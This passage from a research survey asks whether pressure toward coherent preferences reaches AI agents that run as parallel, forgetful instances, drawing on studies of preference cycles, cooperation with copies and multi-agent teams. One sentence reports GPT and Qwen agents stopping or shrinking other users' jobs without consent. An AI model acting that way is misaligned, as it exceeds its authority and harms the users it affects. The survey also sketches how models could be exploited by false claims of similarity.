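Under these conditions, the agent has no reason to force a later response, because it already expects to respond at least as well without interference. The fourth condition still excludes coordination failures, to which copies and forgetful agents are particularly prone. Demski and colleagues consider the third condition rather strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, which raises self-reference problems that they leave open.

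All these results use the agent's prior to evaluate self-modification, so an agent could satisfy every condition and still keep a bad policy because its prior was bad. The problem is worse for an agent with limited computing power, whose early beliefs may be almost arbitrary because it hasn't had time to think. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act on its later reasoning whenever that is advantageous, much as UDT 1.1 acts on the practice tosses. They conjecture that additional constraints on the agent's beliefs would make this possible but have not proved it.

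## Whether the pressure toward coherence reaches AI systems that run in parallel and forget

Developers supply most of the policy of today's AI agents by adjusting the weights of a large language model, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. No agent in use today picks a complete policy before it starts work. Pressure toward coherence can act on an agent through this training, through developers' and users' choices between finished systems, or through the agent's reasoning about itself while it runs.

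### How people run AI agents

An operator loads the same weights onto many computers and can serve thousands of users at once. Each running instance reads its context, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so whatever an instance learns exists only in its context and any files it writes.

Without such files, each conversation "starts cold", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. To make up for this, the software usually summarizes each session and puts the summary, along with a profile of the user, into the next instance's instructions. Long sessions also lose detail, because when the context gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Developers call this compaction. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long sessions with two coding agents,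 Claude Code and Codex CLI. The software had compacted 42 of them at least once, for a total of 169 compactions.

Instances also work in groups. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a project in which agents share a goal and a group chat, but each has its own computer and memory files.

Some forgetting is deliberate. One reason is privacy, and Tewolde and colleagues point to the right to be forgotten in European law. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a commercial use. Someone buying information wants to inspect it first, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. An instance running on secure hardware could inspect the information for the buyer and provably forget it if there is no sale. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks* (DeChant, 2025) proposes, for safety reasons, that users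 be able to delete an agent's memories and that agents be unable to edit them. An agent under these rules couldn't rely on a note to itself to protect it from a dealer.

### Whose account the losses come out of

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists several things that might count as "the AI": the weights, an instance, the collective of instances, a lineage of successive versions, and a model and the software around it. It doesn't choose among them, because the same recognizable character can occur in more than one. Coherence arguments depend more on who bears the losses than on which of these counts as the AI.

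Suppose three instances have the circular preferences for a clock, a lamp and a rug. One trades a clock and $1 for a rug, another trades a rug and $1 for a lamp, and the third trades a lamp and $1 for a clock. If they all work for one firm, it ends up with the same three things and $3 less. The dealer can make all three trades at once. But if the instances work for three customers who share these preferences, each customer has paid $1 for something they like better, and nobody has made a dominated choice.

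For losses within a single session, the agent is the instance. It can see its own trades, so the usual coherence argument applies. When several instances draw on one account, the agent is the group. The weights hold no assets, but they determine what every instance does in every context, so they serve as the policy. Two instances with identical contexts are at the same information set.

### What training rewards

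In reinforcement learning, instances attempt many tasks, a scoring method grades each attempt, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more probable. In effect, it tries to raise

Σ P(c) × (average score in context c),

where the sum runs over all the contexts c that occur in training. This rewards a policy across all its uses, even though no instance ever compares policies.

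How trades are scored determines whether training removes a loss that several instances cause together. Suppose one instance buys a ticket on X for $0.95 and another sells a matching one for $0.55, as the noon and night selves did. If the developers score each trade by the money it eventually makes, the scores add up to −$0.40 whether or not X is true. Training then discourages this pair of trades, which would produce coherence in the weights even though the instances share no memory and neither knows about the other. But if a human rater sees one trade at a time and approves of swapping a clock for a rug, a rug for a lamp and a lamp for a clock, training strengthens the habit that costs the firm $3.

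Before reinforcement learning, models learn to predict text, and this training doesn't count losses across contexts. Dragonevskiy proves this for a simple case in which half the writers in a body of text assert a claim, half deny it, and the two groups' styles differ somewhat. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim 60% in one style and 40% in the other. A trader can then buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true from the model for 40 cents in one style and sell it back for 60 cents in the other, for a certain profit of 20 cents. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the training never compares the two answers.

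Dragonevskiy then trained small models against a trader that looked for such bets. The guaranteed profit from bets on a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold. Half of the runs ended in uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded accurate probabilities. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, seemed coherent partly because it was nearly certain about most claims. Training can also install a particular utility function, at least for a narrow task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning gave an open model a chosen level of risk aversion, and its investment choices closely matched the target.

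Training may get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even if the score counts every loss. Suppose two instances play the game that pays 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 for a mismatch. If the weights send each instance right with probability p, the average score is 2p² + (1 − p)², and its slope is 6p − 2. Small steps therefore increase p only if it starts above 1/3. If p starts at 20%, the instances end up always going left, which earns half of what they could get. Developers could avoid this by adding randomness early in training, which would push p toward 1/2, or by showing the model examples of going right. In a real network, each weight affects many responses at once, which may help training escape some of these policies but also cause it to get stuck at others.

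Scoring each instance separately creates another problem. In the giving game, each copy either takes $1 or gives the other $3. If their shared weights make them give with probability g, each copy earns 1 + 2g dollars on average, so they earn the most by always giving. Training leads to this policy if it credits each action with both copies' earnings, because giving adds $2 more to the total than taking does. If it credits each action only with the acting copy's earnings, the copies learn to take even though the same weights control both, and each copy is then coherent but the group is not.

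### Selection and reflection

Developers and users also choose between finished systems, and they may drop the ones that cost them money. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions the idea that optimization eliminates agents that are open to sure losses, but he is sceptical of it. Copying gives another reason for doubt, because customers see only their own sessions, and none of the three customers in the example has anything to complain about. A firm that owns all three accounts can see that it has lost $3. It could switch to a more coherent model, but it could also keep the model and add a spending limit, a shared log or a single agent that approves every trade. These additions would make the system as a whole coherent without changing the model's weights.

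Selection can also favour forgetting. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents did better on long tasks when the software periodically cleared their context than when it kept a moving window of recent exchanges. Users may also prefer a forgetful system for privacy. Such a system has less of the record it would need to apply Thornley's rule or stick to a plan.

A system's own reflection has even less reach by itself, because an instance can review only the choices in its context. If it notices that it has traded in a circle, it can stop, but the next instance won't know about the circle unless someone saves the discovery or trains the weights on it. However, an instance can ask what rule all the instances should follow. If each one works through the same problem and reaches the same answer, they may coordinate without communicating, just as a forgetful agent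 can reconstruct its plan when one plan is clearly best.

### Preferences across fresh instances

The best-known measurement suggests that coherence increases with capability. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between many pairs of these outcomes. They fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation, and checked how well the utilities predicted other choices.

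The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three randomly selected outcomes were circular was below 1%. These models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

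Mazeika and colleagues sampled the answers independently, so their results describe the model's weights rather than one instance's effort to be consistent. The weights are what matter against a dealer who meets a new instance at every offer. An agent that keeps no record is safe from such a dealer only if the trades it accepts fit a complete ranking. But 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million groups of three, so even if only 1% of these were cyclic, there would be about 200,000 preference cycles. A dealer could exploit the model with just one of them, provided the outcomes in it are for sale.

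The method also hides one kind of inconsistency, because it averages over the order in which the options appear. Suppose a model has no firm preference between a job in Lisbon and one in Oslo, and picks whichever comes first. It does the same when the Lisbon salary is $100 lower. Averaging makes both cases look like indifference. But a dealer who controls the order can move the model from the better Lisbon job to Oslo, and then from Oslo to the worse Lisbon job.

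Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, gave these preferences a harder test. They took 100 of the statements and wrote a series of seven versions of each, in which one important feature became steadily stronger. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing the statement should never fall as the statement gets better. Averaged across 16 model configurations, this was true of only 59.5% of the series. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1% when it reasoned before answering. The models could usually tell which version was better, since they got the order right 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly.

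Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. With reasoning, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning raised the scores of five and lowered the score of the sixth, GLM-4.5. This is some evidence that reflection inside separate instances can make the weights' overall behaviour more coherent, even though each instance's reasoning is lost after it answers.

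The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A fall from 90% to 85% counts as a failure, although the model prefers A to B both times and a dealer could gain little from the difference. Steadily rising curves fitted the choices well. The two studies are therefore compatible, because the models' preferences have a clear overall order with many local reversals. Neither study shows how many of those reversals would lose the model money.

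### Summaries, framing and long sessions

An instance that receives a summary from an earlier one may still decide differently. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 19 models received their own first answer as context and then decided again. The share of changed decisions ranged from 1% to 85% across models. When the models received a fixed text instead, their answers hardly varied, so the changes came from how the experiment produced and inserted the earlier answer, not from randomness in the models. A memory file is therefore a much better safeguard against inconsistent decisions for some models than for others.

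The wording and order of options can also affect a model's choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options. When the time horizon was one to five years, several families of models often changed their answer if the order of the two options was swapped. Describing the situation differently shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others.

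Ding and colleagues studied what a long session does to a model. They copied the context of a real coding session at 12 points, asked each copy some unrelated questions, and then discarded it so that the questions couldn't affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of similar length. One model said it had no favourite programming language after the meaningless text, but chose Python after the coding session. On a scale from 0 to 3 measuring how a model talks about itself, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual manner as an assistant. Compaction did not reliably reverse this, but inserting a short reminder usually did. How a model talks about itself may not affect what it would trade, but the study does show that two instances with the same weights can report different preferences because of the work they have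 been doing.

### Choices that involve a copy

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the giving game. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always chose the selfish option.

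Six models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its rate fell back to zero as similarity rose further. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. As similarity rose, they increasingly argued that the other player would reason as they did. So they seem to have treated a near-copy as a separate player whose choice they could predict, not as a member of the same team. Kundu and colleagues model this by assuming that if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b. In the giving game, giving is then the better choice when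 b is above 1/3, the same threshold as for evidential reasoners.

Whether this kind of cooperation is sensible depends on whether the claim of similarity is true. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. A selfish stranger who convinced such a model that it was facing a copy could take $4 and leave the model with nothing.

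Exact copies can also fail because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents each had to choose option A, choose option B, or wait. A group could complete all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In some groups the agents all received the same random number, and in others they received different numbers. The total number of requests for A hardly changed, at 158 out of 216 with different numbers and 160 with a shared number. But different numbers spread the requests more usefully within groups, and 9 of the 24 groups that had them completed every job. They helped the agents make different choices, as serial numbers did for the two copies of a program sharing a van.

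### Separate agents against one shared agent

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving all the users of a shared resource with a team in which each agent served one user. They tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing an overnight budget for AI use, developers trying to merge their code before a deadline, urgent patients needing appointments at a full clinic, and personal assistants arranging group orders and bookings.

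The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could communicate. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
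| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the personal assistant setting, a single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as a team did. Teams that could not send messages got only 7% and 2% of the best possible value from the shared budget.

The causes varied. As budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. In the personal assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had almost always received the user's request but often hadn't read it before ordering.

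Simple changes helped a great deal. Clearer instructions raised the clinic teams' success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than the single agents' rates. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% for just running them again. An operator may therefore be able to stop such losses without changing the model's preferences.

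The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate memories, because the single agent had everyone's information and also worked for everyone. Opus 5's failures at the clinic suggest that memory was only part of the problem. When patients' details arrived over several calls, the agent that acted already had all the urgent facts in 57% of the cases where the patient missed the deadline. A low team score also doesn't mean that any agent was incoherent. Each agent worked for one user, and a result with less total value may still be better for some users. The loss matters to a lab that pays for the whole budget, but not necessarily to a researcher whose own jobs finished.

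### The test that is missing

None of these experiments tests whether instances that share no memory can resist exploitation. Mazeika and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues asked models for their preferences with nothing at stake. Paliskara and colleagues gave agents something to lose, but no trader was trying to take it. Dragonevskiy comes closest, by calculating what a trader could earn from the probabilities a model gives in separate contexts. However, those bets concern only whether claims are true, and the models are far smaller than the ones people use as agents.

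A direct test would let a dealer trade with many sessions of one model that draw on a common account. The dealer should know no more than the sessions do. Experimenters could then compare the total losses of sessions that share a log, sessions that have only serial numbers, and sessions that have neither. If the log prevented the loss, the cause would be missing memory. If serial numbers alone prevented it, the cause would be a failure to divide up the work. If neither helped, the model might have circular preferences that it would act on even with a perfect record.
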